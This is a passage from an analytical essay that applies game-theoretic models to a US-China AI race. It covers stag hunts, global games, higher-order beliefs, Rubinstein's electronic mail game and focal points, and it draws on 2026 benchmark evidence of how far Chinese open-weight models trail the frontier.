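The second case occurs, for example, when d and μ are the same but F(c) = (c/8)². Costs still run from 0 to 8, but only 6 percent of types have a cost below 2, compared with 25 percent in the uniform case. About 0.4 percent of types arm regardless. The chance of facing one of them leads a few others to arm, but the total stays just under 0.5 percent because too few types have slightly higher costs to keep the contagion going.

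Everyone arming is still an equilibrium in this example. If each state began by expecting its rival to arm with a probability above about 60 percent, the same kind of reasoning would raise the share of types that arm to 100 percent. The result therefore depends on the states' initial expectations, as in an ordinary stag hunt. In the uniform example, fear of rare hostile types leads to a race whatever the states first expect, even if they begin with full confidence in each other.

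The result also changes if some types would not arm even against an armed rival, as in Baliga and Sjöström's *The Hobbesian Trap*. If costs are uniform between 0 and 12, with d still at 10, there is again only one equilibrium, but the share of types that arm rises from 4 percent to only 20 percent. States with costs above 10 never arm, so their rivals have less to fear. A government would be one of these types if it expected a catastrophe so severe, as with a very large L, that it would hold back whatever its rival did. The possibility that a rival is such a government can make restraint safer.

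### From weapons to AI

The terms of the model have the following counterparts in an AI race.

| Term | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Arming | Racing |
| c | The money and danger that a state associates with its own racing, less any private benefit such as prestige |
| d | The loss from holding back while the rival races |
| μ | The gain from racing while the rival holds back |
| F | How likely each level of c is in a rival government |
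| Dominant-strategy type | A government that will race whatever its rival does |

It makes sense to treat c as private information. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a weapon's true cost depends on what else a leader wants to do with the resources, and that its benefits may include pleasing an important constituency. For AI, c also depends on how seriously a government takes the danger from its own systems, which its public statements may not reveal.

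But in this model c is the same whether or not the rival arms, which Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge is a real restriction. If joining a race adds less danger than starting one, as in the earlier example, a state loses less by racing when its rival is already racing, so fear of the rival becomes a stronger reason to race.

The parameter d applies less well to AI. In the model, a state that arms is always at least as strong as its rival, so arming removes the whole loss. A state that races to build AI can still lose the race, and it can suffer from an accident in the rival's laboratories whether it races or not. Harm that racing cannot prevent has no bearing on the state's choice, so d should include only the part of the loss that racing would prevent. In the uniform example, if racing prevented half of the loss of 10, d would be 5 and only about 14 percent of types would end up racing.

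The model is also meant for cases where μ is small. A government that thinks the first superintelligence will be militarily decisive may consider μ enormous. With μ at 4 in the uniform example, half of all types would race whatever their rival did. The other half would still race out of fear, but a state would then have good reason to think its rival hostile, and the race could be explained without a long chain of suspicion.

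Baliga and Sjöström treat each country as a single actor with well-defined preferences, though they note that extremists on both sides may prefer that negotiations fail. In AI, private companies make many of the decisions that set the pace of development. A government may have little wish to race even while its companies race against each other, and a rival state could find it hard to distinguish this from a national policy.

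F is the hardest term to estimate. An intelligence service might judge how likely it is that a rival government is determined to race. To predict a contagion, it would also need to know how likely every lesser degree of determination is, across the whole range of costs.

### What the result depends on

The multiplier condition must hold at every possible cost, so the contagion requires uncertainty over a wide range of rival costs. Suppose that each state is 95 percent sure that its rival's cost is between 3 and 5, with d and μ as before. Even if every rival type outside that range raced, p would be only 5 percent, and racing would be worthwhile only for types with a cost below 0.98. The types between 3 and 5 could then hold back in equilibrium. A 5 percent chance of a hostile rival would do little harm here, although a chance of about the same size makes a race certain in the uniform example.

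The same thing happens when there are only a few distinct types, as in Kydd's model. Suppose 6 percent of states are dominant-strategy types and the rest have a cost of 4. A state with a cost of 4 races only if it sees at least a 37 percent chance that its rival will. With no intermediate types to raise the chance from 6 percent to 37, contagion never begins. Baliga and Sjöström make the same comparison, noting that if greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, states that seek only security have no reason to arm. It's hard to say which version is closer to real governments. Their attitudes to AI risk surely vary by degrees, but a rival may have enough evidence to rule out most of the range.

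Kydd later judged that spirals between states that seek only security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote this judgment and find that it need not hold when the states interact repeatedly.

The fear also has to be mutual. If one state's preferences are common knowledge, no contagion can occur. In the uniform example, suppose everyone knows State B's cost and it is at least 1.09, as it is 86 percent of the time. Then there is an equilibrium in which B holds back, and A does too unless it is a dominant-strategy type. B accepts the 6 percent chance that A will race, and A holds back because it knows B has no reason to race. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. Transparency by one of the two governments might therefore be enough to make restraint possible, although merely announcing peaceful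 preferences would not make them common knowledge. Baliga and Sjöström also prove that costless messages can make a race very unlikely if dominant-strategy types are rare enough.

In the model, each state chooses once, without seeing what the other does. But AI development takes years, and each side can observe at least some of the other's progress. Jervis argues that when being exploited would do a state little harm, it can wait for the other's move instead of defecting out of fear. A state would be in this position if it could see its rival start to race and still catch up, but not if the rival could race in secret or gain a lasting lead from a short burst of progress.

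The model also cannot settle the argument between the spiral and deterrence accounts because, as Baliga and Sjöström say, it assumes that conflict comes from mutual distrust. They add that a deterrence theorist might defend an arms race by arguing that it makes war too damaging to start. That defense would be less persuasive for AI if much of the danger came from the systems themselves.

The assumption that the two states' types are independent is perhaps the least realistic for AI. How bad racing would be for each government depends partly on the same facts, such as how hard it is to control advanced systems. Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold despite such a shared influence, as long as enough variation between the states remains. But if the shared facts matter a great deal, a state can use its own estimate of the danger to infer something about what its rival is likely to believe.

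## Racing on uncertain estimates of a rival's progress

Much of what makes racing attractive or dangerous is the same for both states, such as how large a military advantage advanced AI would bring and how hard it is to control. Neither government knows these facts exactly, and their estimates differ a little because each relies on its own scientists and spies. Economists study this situation with global games, coordination games in which each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error. Even tiny errors can rule out mutual restraint between two states that are almost certain they are in a stag hunt. Unlike the contagion among independent types, this result does not require the states' private characteristics to vary widely.

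### A stag hunt with small errors

Carlsson and van Damme first studied such games in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). Morris and Shin explain the reasoning with an example of two investors in *Global Games* (2000), and the same steps apply to the first stag hunt table if we add a term θ to the payoff from racing. θ is an extra benefit of racing that is the same for both states. It is higher if a lead is worth more or racing is safer, and it can be negative.

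| | **B holds back** | **B races** |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 + θ |
| **A races** | 3 + θ, 0 | 2 + θ, 2 + θ |

Suppose first that both states know θ. Whatever its rival does, each state does best to race if θ is above 1 and to show restraint if θ is below −2. Between these values, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the trust threshold is (2 + θ)/3.

Suppose that neither state sees θ. Each has a private estimate, equal to θ plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Neither state knows anything else about θ. A state with an estimate of x therefore expects θ to be x on average. It also expects its rival's estimate to be near x, and equally likely to be above or below it.

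Let q be the probability that the rival races. The expected gain from racing rather than holding back is:

q(2 + x) + (1 − q)(x − 1) = x + 3q − 1

A state with an estimate above 1 races even if q is zero. If σ is 0.1, a state with an estimate of 0.9 has a 24 percent chance of facing a rival whose estimate is above 1 and who will therefore certainly race. This means q is at least 0.24 and the gain from racing is at least 0.62, so the state with the 0.9 estimate races too. The same argument applies to every estimate down to 0.79. Each state can work this out about the other, so a state with an estimate slightly below 0.79 also races, and repeating the argument extends this to still lower estimates.

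The same process works upward from low estimates. A state with an estimate below −2 holds back whatever it expects its rival to do, which makes restraint safe for a state with a slightly higher estimate. The table shows how far each process gets after a given number of steps.

| Step | A state must race if its estimate is above | A state must hold back if its estimate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
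| 2 | 0.79 | −1.79 |
| 3 | 0.63 | −1.63 |
| 5 | 0.38 | −1.38 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 25 | −0.41 | −0.59 |
| Limit | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The two processes meet at a cut-off of −0.5. If a state's estimate is exactly at the cut-off, its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it, so q is 1/2. The state must also be indifferent between racing and holding back, so x + 3/2 − 1 = 0, which gives x = −0.5. Since σ does not appear in this equation, the cut-off stays at −0.5 however small the errors are.

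When θ is 0, the payoffs are those of the original table. Two states that knew this could hold back and get 4 each. With a typical error of 0.1, both will almost certainly have estimates well above −0.5, so both race and get 2 each. They also race for every other θ between −0.5 and 1, although mutual restraint would be better for both and would be an equilibrium if they knew θ. When θ is between −2 and −0.5, the errors have the opposite effect and leave restraint as the only outcome.

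The outcome switches when the trust threshold passes 1/2, the point where mutual racing becomes risk dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that in any game with two players and two actions, eliminating bad strategies forces the players into the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors in their estimates shrink to zero. In the earlier example of a race that might end in catastrophe, two states with slightly different estimates of the payoffs would hold back if the loss L was clearly above 93 and race if it was clearly below.

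The argument requires at least a small chance that θ is extreme enough to make one action dominant. If it were common knowledge that θ was between −1 and 0.5, the elimination could not start. Such extremes are easy to imagine for AI, because nobody can yet rule out either a decisive military advantage or a loss of control that would ruin the winner.

It is less clear that governments would reason through 25 steps, and smaller errors in their estimates would require even more. Morris and Shin reply that the result doesn't depend on players reasoning this way. A player who treats every possible level of participation by the others as equally likely will make the same choice. With one rival, that means assuming even odds that it will show restraint. Morris and Shin offer this as a shortcut for predicting behavior and concede that it doesn't adequately describe the reasoning itself. It should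 work best when a government has little idea what its rival will do, since a government with good evidence of its rival's restraint has no reason to assume even odds.

### When both sides see the same estimate

Governments also see information that they know their rivals see, such as published test scores. Suppose that, besides their private estimates, both states see a public estimate y, with a typical error of τ. A private estimate is direct evidence about θ but only indirect evidence about the rival's view, whereas each state knows that the other has seen the same public estimate.

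In Morris and Shin's model, there is still only one equilibrium if the private estimates are precise enough compared with the public one. Rescaled to the payoffs above, their condition is:

**(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π/9**

In their investment game, the right-hand side is 2π. The 9 appears here because the rival's choice changes the gain from racing by 3 instead of 1. If τ is 0.5, the condition holds when σ is at most about 0.28. If τ falls to 0.1, σ must be below about 0.012. Private estimates must therefore improve much faster than public ones to keep the outcome unique.

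When the condition fails, the game has several equilibria for some values of the public estimate. Suppose that σ and τ are both 0.1 and the public estimate is 0. In one equilibrium, each state holds back unless its overall estimate of θ is close to 1 or higher. In another, each state races unless its overall estimate is close to −2 or lower. The precise public estimate makes restraint possible again, but only if the states expect it of each other. If the public estimate were −1, its precision would do harm, because it would make a race possible again when private estimates alone would have led both states to hold back.

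Public information has an outsized effect even when there is only one equilibrium. With σ at 0.25 and τ at 0.5, a state gives its private estimate four times as much weight as the public one when estimating θ. If the public estimate is −1, the state races only if its private estimate is above about 1.1. Raising the public estimate to 0 lowers this cut-off by 3.2, to about −2.1. The cut-off would fall by only 0.25 if the state used the public estimate solely to learn about θ. The rest of the fall comes from what the state infers about its rival's choice.

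Morris and Shin call this the publicity multiplier, and suggest it explains why financial markets seem to overreact to central bankers who state the obvious. In an AI race, a widely reported test score could similarly change governments' actions much more than their experts' beliefs.

*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2007) lists objections to this kind of analysis. The players' own actions can produce public information, as trading produces prices, and this can restore multiple equilibria. It is also often unclear what the noisy signals are in real life, so it is hard to argue about their relative precision. Both objections apply to AI. Companies produce public information about the race whenever they release a model, and nobody has measured σ or τ for either government.

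### Temptation and fear

If two states know the payoffs, mutual restraint is an equilibrium whenever its payoff, R, is at least T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. This is true however low S, the payoff from holding back alone, may be. If each state instead estimates the payoffs with a small private error, S matters too, because each must consider that its rival may have reached a different judgment. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) use this difference to study how weapons affect peace in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*.

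In their model, two armed groups decide each period whether to stay peaceful or attack. R is now the value of permanent peace, T the payoff from a surprise attack, S the payoff from suffering one, and P the payoff when both attack at once. The predatory motive for attacking is T − R, and the preemptive motive is P − S. If the groups know the payoffs, peace is possible as long as the predatory motive is not positive. If the groups have slightly different information and equal stocks of weapons, peace survives only if R − T is greater than P − S.

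More weapons make every kind of conflict worse. When payoffs are known, this always helps peace because it lowers T. When each side estimates the payoffs with private errors, the effect depends on which payoff falls most. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Weapons | R | T | P | S | R − T | P − S | Peace survives small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
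| Intermediate | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Extremely destructive | 4 | −19 | −20 | −20.5 | 23 | 0.5 | Yes |

Intermediate weapons make attacking less tempting than before, but they make being attacked so much worse that fear outweighs the reduced temptation. When weapons are extremely destructive, there is little to gain from preemption because it hardly matters who strikes first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic guns fuel civil wars.

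They also find that inequality in strength can promote peace. A much stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one, so neither has much reason to preempt. The weaker group must still keep enough weapons to deter an attack. Outside intervention can also promote peace, even if it comes late, by reducing the harm to the victim.

The model takes the stocks of weapons as given, so it applies only loosely to an AI race, in which the sides are deciding what to build. It does suggest asking whom a new capability would hurt most. An advance that made falling behind much worse, without making racing more dangerous for the racer, would resemble the intermediate weapons, while one that threatened both sides equally would be more like the nuclear weapons. The finding about inequality is harder to transfer because, in the model of Roussel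 and colleagues, a large lead can leave only the side that is behind racing.

### Is it safer to know a rival's capability?

Even if private errors can cause a race, two states would not always be safer if they knew exactly how advanced each other's AI was. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that it depends on how decisive a small lead is. Their model has only one symmetric equilibrium when capabilities are private and only one equilibrium when they are public, so information changes how much danger each state accepts rather than selecting between a restraint equilibrium and a racing one.

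In the model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much more likely. The winner then deploys the technology, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures the enmity between them.

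When the states know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. If the slightest advantage decides the race, the leader's level of safety is its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe, one ahead by 0.45 accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and one ahead by 0.09 accepts a 90 percent chance.

When each state knows only its own capability, a highly capable state can be careful because it will probably win, while a state with low capability cuts safety in the hope of catching up. If small advantages decide the race, a weak state can win only against another weak one, which limits the danger. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore riskier than private knowledge when small advantages are decisive and enmity is strong. Public knowledge is safer when luck plays a larger part, because cutting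 safety then improves a state's chances less, and states that know they are close become careful again much faster than states that are guessing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a state that does not know even its own capability takes no more risk than one that does. Decisiveness usually raises the danger, which is also higher in a version of the model where the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's.

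They illustrate the results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, was public proof of Soviet progress. The United States, which had been close behind, sped up its own program and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program hidden, and its rivals did not respond with programs of their own.

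These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and the missile race was partly a competition to build more missiles, while the model concerns a race to be first. Fear of a German bomb helped push the Manhattan Project to favor speed over safety, but Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race.

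They advise openness early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and think secrecy may be safer in the final stages. To apply this to AI, a government would need to know how decisive a small lead is. A lead of a few months might matter a great deal if AI systems could soon design much better successors, but little if rivals could quickly copy each advance.

### How far behind is China?

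Public evidence from late 2026 supports several estimates of the gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, and found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

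That figure depends on the dates and the index used. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 only because 29 days passed. The programmer Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that Moonshot had already been selling access to the model since October 23. Counting from that date, the lag at release would be 52 days. In Raschka's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level first, but on the index that Willison quotes, Kimi scored higher than Fable 5.1 and was behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

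Other tests show a longer lag. On a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests on two slightly older Chinese models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026.

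Public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They serve as estimates of China's position only because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. They would leave out a stronger Chinese model that its developer kept closed. Nor can the American lead be inferred from a weak American open-weight model, such as Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison.

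The gap between the United States and China looks much wider in computing power than in the models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. They cite a separate Epoch AI report that illustrates this imbalance at Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest data centers.

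These numbers measure a country's resources, not its achievements. A chip's location also does not show who is using it, since companies can rent computing power abroad. A government that judged the race by chips would still see a large American lead, while one that judged it by released models would see a close contest. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, these beliefs can lead to very different levels of risk.

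None of the estimates covers models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose the leading American company holds a model for four months before releasing it, while its Chinese rival waits one month. A public lag of three months would then mean a real lag of six. If the waiting times were reversed, there would be no real lag.

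Each government can learn more about its own companies' unreleased models than about its rival's, so some information about the lag stays private. Both can see published scores, but the errors in these may be too large to settle what both sides believe. The lag also combines several facts, each of which may affect the two states differently, whereas θ in the global game is a single number that matters equally to both. For example, a narrower gap might persuade the leader that slowing down is too risky and the laggard that it is safe enough.

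## What each side believes the other believes

The United States and China might race even if each were certain that AI competition was a stag hunt and that the other preferred mutual restraint. With the payoffs in the first stag hunt table, State A holds back only if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that State B will too. B follows the same rule, so A has to consider what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on.

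A first-order belief here is a belief about what the rival wants. A second-order belief is about the rival's first-order belief, and a third-order belief is about the rival's second-order belief. Economists call all beliefs above the first order higher-order beliefs. Doubt at any level can lead one side to race.

| Order | What A needs to believe | If A doubts it, A expects B to race because |
|---|---|---|
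| First | B prefers mutual restraint | B wants a lead |
| Second | B believes that A prefers mutual restraint | B fears that A wants a lead |
| Third | B believes that A believes that B prefers mutual restraint | B fears that A will race out of fear of B |

For example, American officials might be 95 percent sure that China's leaders want mutual restraint, but see only a 50 percent chance that those leaders believe the same of the United States. If China's leaders don't believe it, they will race, so the American officials see at most a 50 percent chance of Chinese restraint, which is too low for them to choose restraint themselves. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the United States. Surveys can measure these second-order beliefs by asking people what they think the other side believes.

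### Common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge, which everyone has, from common knowledge. If every student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late, they have mutual knowledge of it, but each may think that nobody else knows. If one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

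The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), a book about how people coordinate. Aumann independently defined it mathematically in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). One of his examples is an event that two people witness while each sees the other there.

An announcement can change what people do even if it tells them only what they already know. In a puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except their own. Suppose there are two guests, Ann and Bob, and both are messy. Each already knows that somebody is messy. The cook announces this and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy guests wipe their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring. Ann then reasons that if her own face were clean, Bob would have known at the first ring that he was the messy one.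 Bob reasons the same way about Ann, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Neither could have drawn this conclusion before the announcement, because neither knew that the other knew somebody was messy.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein devised a game in which two players can confirm a fact to each other many times and still fail to act on it together. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain it with two generals who win only if they attack at the same time. The same reasoning applies to two states in an AI race.

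Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the payoffs are those in the stag hunt table. There is a 10 percent chance that a lead is more valuable and T is 5 instead of 3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Only State A learns which game it is. If it is a stag hunt, A's computer automatically sends B's computer a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. On average, the computers send 100 messages. Each state then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses whether to race.

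1. If A learns that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, it races.
2. If B receives nothing, either the game is a prisoner's dilemma or the first message went missing. B puts the chance of a prisoner's dilemma, in which A races, at 92 percent. B therefore races.
3. If A sends the first message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation went missing. The first possibility is slightly more likely, at 50.3 percent, because B's computer sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. In that case B has received nothing and races. A therefore sees less than a 50 percent chance of restraint, and races.
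4. If B receives the first message and confirms it but hears nothing more, either its confirmation or A's next message went missing. Again the earlier loss is slightly more likely, and by step 3 it would lead A to race. B therefore races.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. After 100 messages, both states know that the game is a stag hunt, both know that both know it, and so on through dozens of levels. Yet both race, because each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to be one message behind.

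At steps 3 and 4, a state can be almost 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint, so a trust threshold clearly below 50 percent would stop the chain. In a global game, small private errors in estimating the payoffs lead to the same dividing line, and Morris and Shin point out that the two kinds of uncertainty have the same implications.

### How much confidence is enough

Common knowledge requires certainty, and governments can rarely be certain of anything about each other. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a level of confidence, p. A fact is common p-belief if both sides believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that both do, and so on at every level.

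The trust threshold, p\*, is the level of confidence that restraint requires. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, proves that two players can coordinate on the better outcome if it is common p\*-belief that neither has payoffs that make the other action dominant. With the payoffs in the table, each state therefore needs 2/3 confidence in the rival's motives, 2/3 confidence that the rival has the same confidence in it, and so on at every level.

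A simpler protocol, in which A's computer sends one message and B's doesn't reply, can provide this confidence. If the message arrives, B is certain that the game is a stag hunt, and A is 99 percent sure that B knows. It is then common 99 percent belief that the game is a stag hunt. In one equilibrium, A holds back whenever it sends the message and B holds back whenever it receives it, so both hold back in 99 percent of stag hunts. Mutual restraint would still be possible if the message had only a 2/3 chance of arriving.

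The confirmations in Rubinstein's game make things worse because each state has to worry about the ones that don't arrive. Morris notes that more information can reduce common p-belief. If both states had known only the initial 90 percent chance of a stag hunt, mutual restraint would have been an equilibrium, since the expected payoff would have been 3.2 for racing alone and 4 for holding back. One reliable message also makes restraint possible, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium because a state that expects its rival to ignore the message should ignore it too.

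Communication matters less when mutual restraint is risk dominant. In the earlier catastrophe example with L at 100, the trust threshold is 4/9. If two states with those payoffs have the same prior probabilities, including a 1 percent chance of a prisoner's dilemma, a formula in Morris and Shin implies an equilibrium in which both hold back at least 95 percent of the time, however badly they communicate. If that chance is 10 percent, the minimum falls to 50 percent.

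High confidence may also be insufficient if the states choose a pace from a continuous range instead of either racing or holding back. Morris and Shin imagine two friends who want to meet at the same spot on a long street. They prefer a bar at one end when it is dry and a restaurant at the other end when it is wet. One friend sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. Each shifts a little toward where the other would go if the forecast were wrong, then allows for the other's shift, and so on. In equilibrium they meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Two states that mainly wanted to match each other's pace might similarly be unable to adjust it to their private estimates of the danger. A fixed limit, or one tied to something both could plainly see, would avoid this problem.

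### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

In Rubinstein's game, the only possible communication failure is a lost message, but governments can also misinterpret what they see. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, which the following hypothetical AI cases illustrate.

Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. State A might suspect that State B wants to dominate it and has the computing power for a secret training run.

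Misperception means observing a rival's actions imperfectly. For example, B might stop training its largest models for safety reasons, and A might mistake the pause for a trick to hide work elsewhere.

Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has perceived or how much it trusts you. A might restrict chip exports to keep the chips out of weapons, and B might see this as an attempt to contain its whole economy. If B then starts a crash program and A doesn't know how B interpreted the restrictions, A may think the program is unprovoked.

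Acemoglu and Wolitzky see similar disagreements over Taiwan. Most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island was consistent with the status quo, but China viewed it as a major escalation. When China's defense minister said his country would fight to the end if Taiwan seceded, Americans saw an escalation, but China maintained its position was unchanged.

In their model of misperception, one state moves first and the other responds to what it thinks it saw. With the stag hunt payoffs, if the two choose simultaneously, A will hold back as long as it puts the chance that B always races below 1/3. If A moves first and B sees its choice perfectly, this limit rises to 1/2, because racing would certainly provoke B to race. If B mistakes restraint for racing 10 percent of the time, the limit drops to 44 percent. If B makes this mistake more than 25 percent of the time, the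 limit is below 1/3, and restraint is harder than when the two choose simultaneously.

A single misperception can also destroy trust. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A always races, and knows that it mistakes restraint for racing 10 percent of the time. If B then thinks it sees A race, it should raise its estimate to 71 percent (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10)). B will then race too, even if A held back.

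The model assumes that nobody ever mistakes racing for restraint. This assumption fits AI poorly, because a state that trained an AI system in secret would be trying to cause that mistake. Apparent restraint should therefore reassure a rival less than it does in the model.

Misperceptions are harder to correct when a state doesn't know how its rival perceived its actions. If state A knows that state B misread its pause, A can excuse B's reaction and try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that when two peaceable states meet repeatedly and always know how the other perceived their actions, they eventually settle into peace if their initial mistrust is low enough. If each state's perceptions are private, the two may become trapped in permanent conflict even when misperceptions are rare.

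### Public statements and private assurances

Suppose the leaders of A and B each send the other a private letter promising to hold back if the other does. Even if both letters arrive, neither leader knows whether the other has read and believed his letter. If they instead sign a joint statement in public, each sees the other sign and knows the other sees this too, as in Aumann's example of an event that two people both witness.

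A private meeting can also create common knowledge, but only among the people in the room. A public statement reaches the generals, legislators and company executives whose expectations also affect the race. Briefing them separately might not create common knowledge among them. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) finds that the problem in Rubinstein's game can persist when more than two players meet publicly in groups but never all together.

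A joint statement can also set a date. Morris and Shin consider a message that always arrives, either immediately or after a short delay, so neither side can be sure when the other will act. Each side loses by acting alone, so it waits until it is confident that the other has started. No pair of waiting times gives both sides that confidence, so neither ever starts. Two states that each planned to pause after receiving the other's assurance could have this problem, but a published start date would remove it.

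The statement makes it common knowledge what the two governments said, but not that they meant it. A government that would race whatever the other did could sign it too. The statement could also cause a misunderstanding if one government takes "guardrails" to mean limits on training and the other takes it to mean rules for chatbots. When the account of a meeting comes from one leader, as with President Trump's remark about "joint guardrails", there is a further risk that the other leader will describe the agreement differently.

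If governments disagree about the danger of AI, publishing their estimates may help them agree. Aumann proves that if two people start with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on different evidence. Suppose two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. Once they honestly tell each other their estimates, both change them to 1/2. However, governments may not start with the same probabilities, and each may suspect the other of bias or dishonesty.

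### Do officials reason this far?

An official who has received 50 confirmations is unlikely to reason through 50 levels of belief. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that people would fail to coordinate after so many messages. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) examines a version of the game in which players reason only a limited number of steps. The trust threshold is 2/3, as in the stag hunt table.

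In the AI race, a level-0 state holds back without reasoning about its rival. A level-1 state expects its rival to be level 0, and states at higher levels expect rivals at levels below their own. A level-4 state holds back if its computer has sent at least three messages, and a level-10 state does so if its computer has sent at least six. If the more sophisticated states also think it likely enough that their rivals reason much less deeply than they do, some fixed number of messages is enough for states at every level to hold back. This holds even if some states reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of all states and know this.

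Limited reasoning can therefore make restraint possible where Rubinstein's analysis rules it out. But this depends on how the level-0 states behave. Strzalecki notes that if they never cooperate, no other state does either. In AI, officials who give the rival little thought may not favor restraint, since they might want to race for prestige or commercial advantage. Experience may also weaken the effect. In an experiment that Strzalecki cites, players coordinated at first but waited for more and more messages as they repeated the game, until coordination became impossible.

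Doubts about what the other side believes could lead even officials who reason only two steps ahead to race. The American officials in the first example decide to race after considering only what China's leaders believe about the United States.

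## Focal points and the people who shape expectations

If a game has several equilibria, players can't work out from the payoffs alone which one to expect. Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can often settle on one anyway. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York City if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. People chose the booth because they expected the other person to think of it, and to expect the same of them, rather than for any special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

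A limit on weapons can be focal in the same way. Schelling's example is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use against each other. Everybody can understand a rule of "no gas" and notice when somebody breaks it, whereas "some gas" would have required agreement on how much, where and against whom, which enemies at war could not negotiate. A limit is therefore more likely to be focal if it is simple and has a precedent, and if both sides can see when somebody crosses it. It doesn't have to be the best limit or a fair one.

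"No racing" does not give states a clear focal point, because restraint depends on how fast a state would go if it expected its rival to race, and nobody can observe that. Each government could sincerely believe that its own pace was moderate and the other's reckless. A discrete limit, such as a ban on one kind of training, avoids this problem. It also makes a violation more informative, because if a state ignores an obvious stopping place, its rival has little reason to expect it to stop at a less obvious one.

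Racing needs no such details, since a state can develop AI as fast as possible without agreeing on anything with its rival. A complete halt is almost as simple, but it gives up the benefits of safe progress. In the earlier catastrophe example, a halt made the game a prisoner's dilemma unless the loss from a catastrophe was very large.

### The phrase "AI race"

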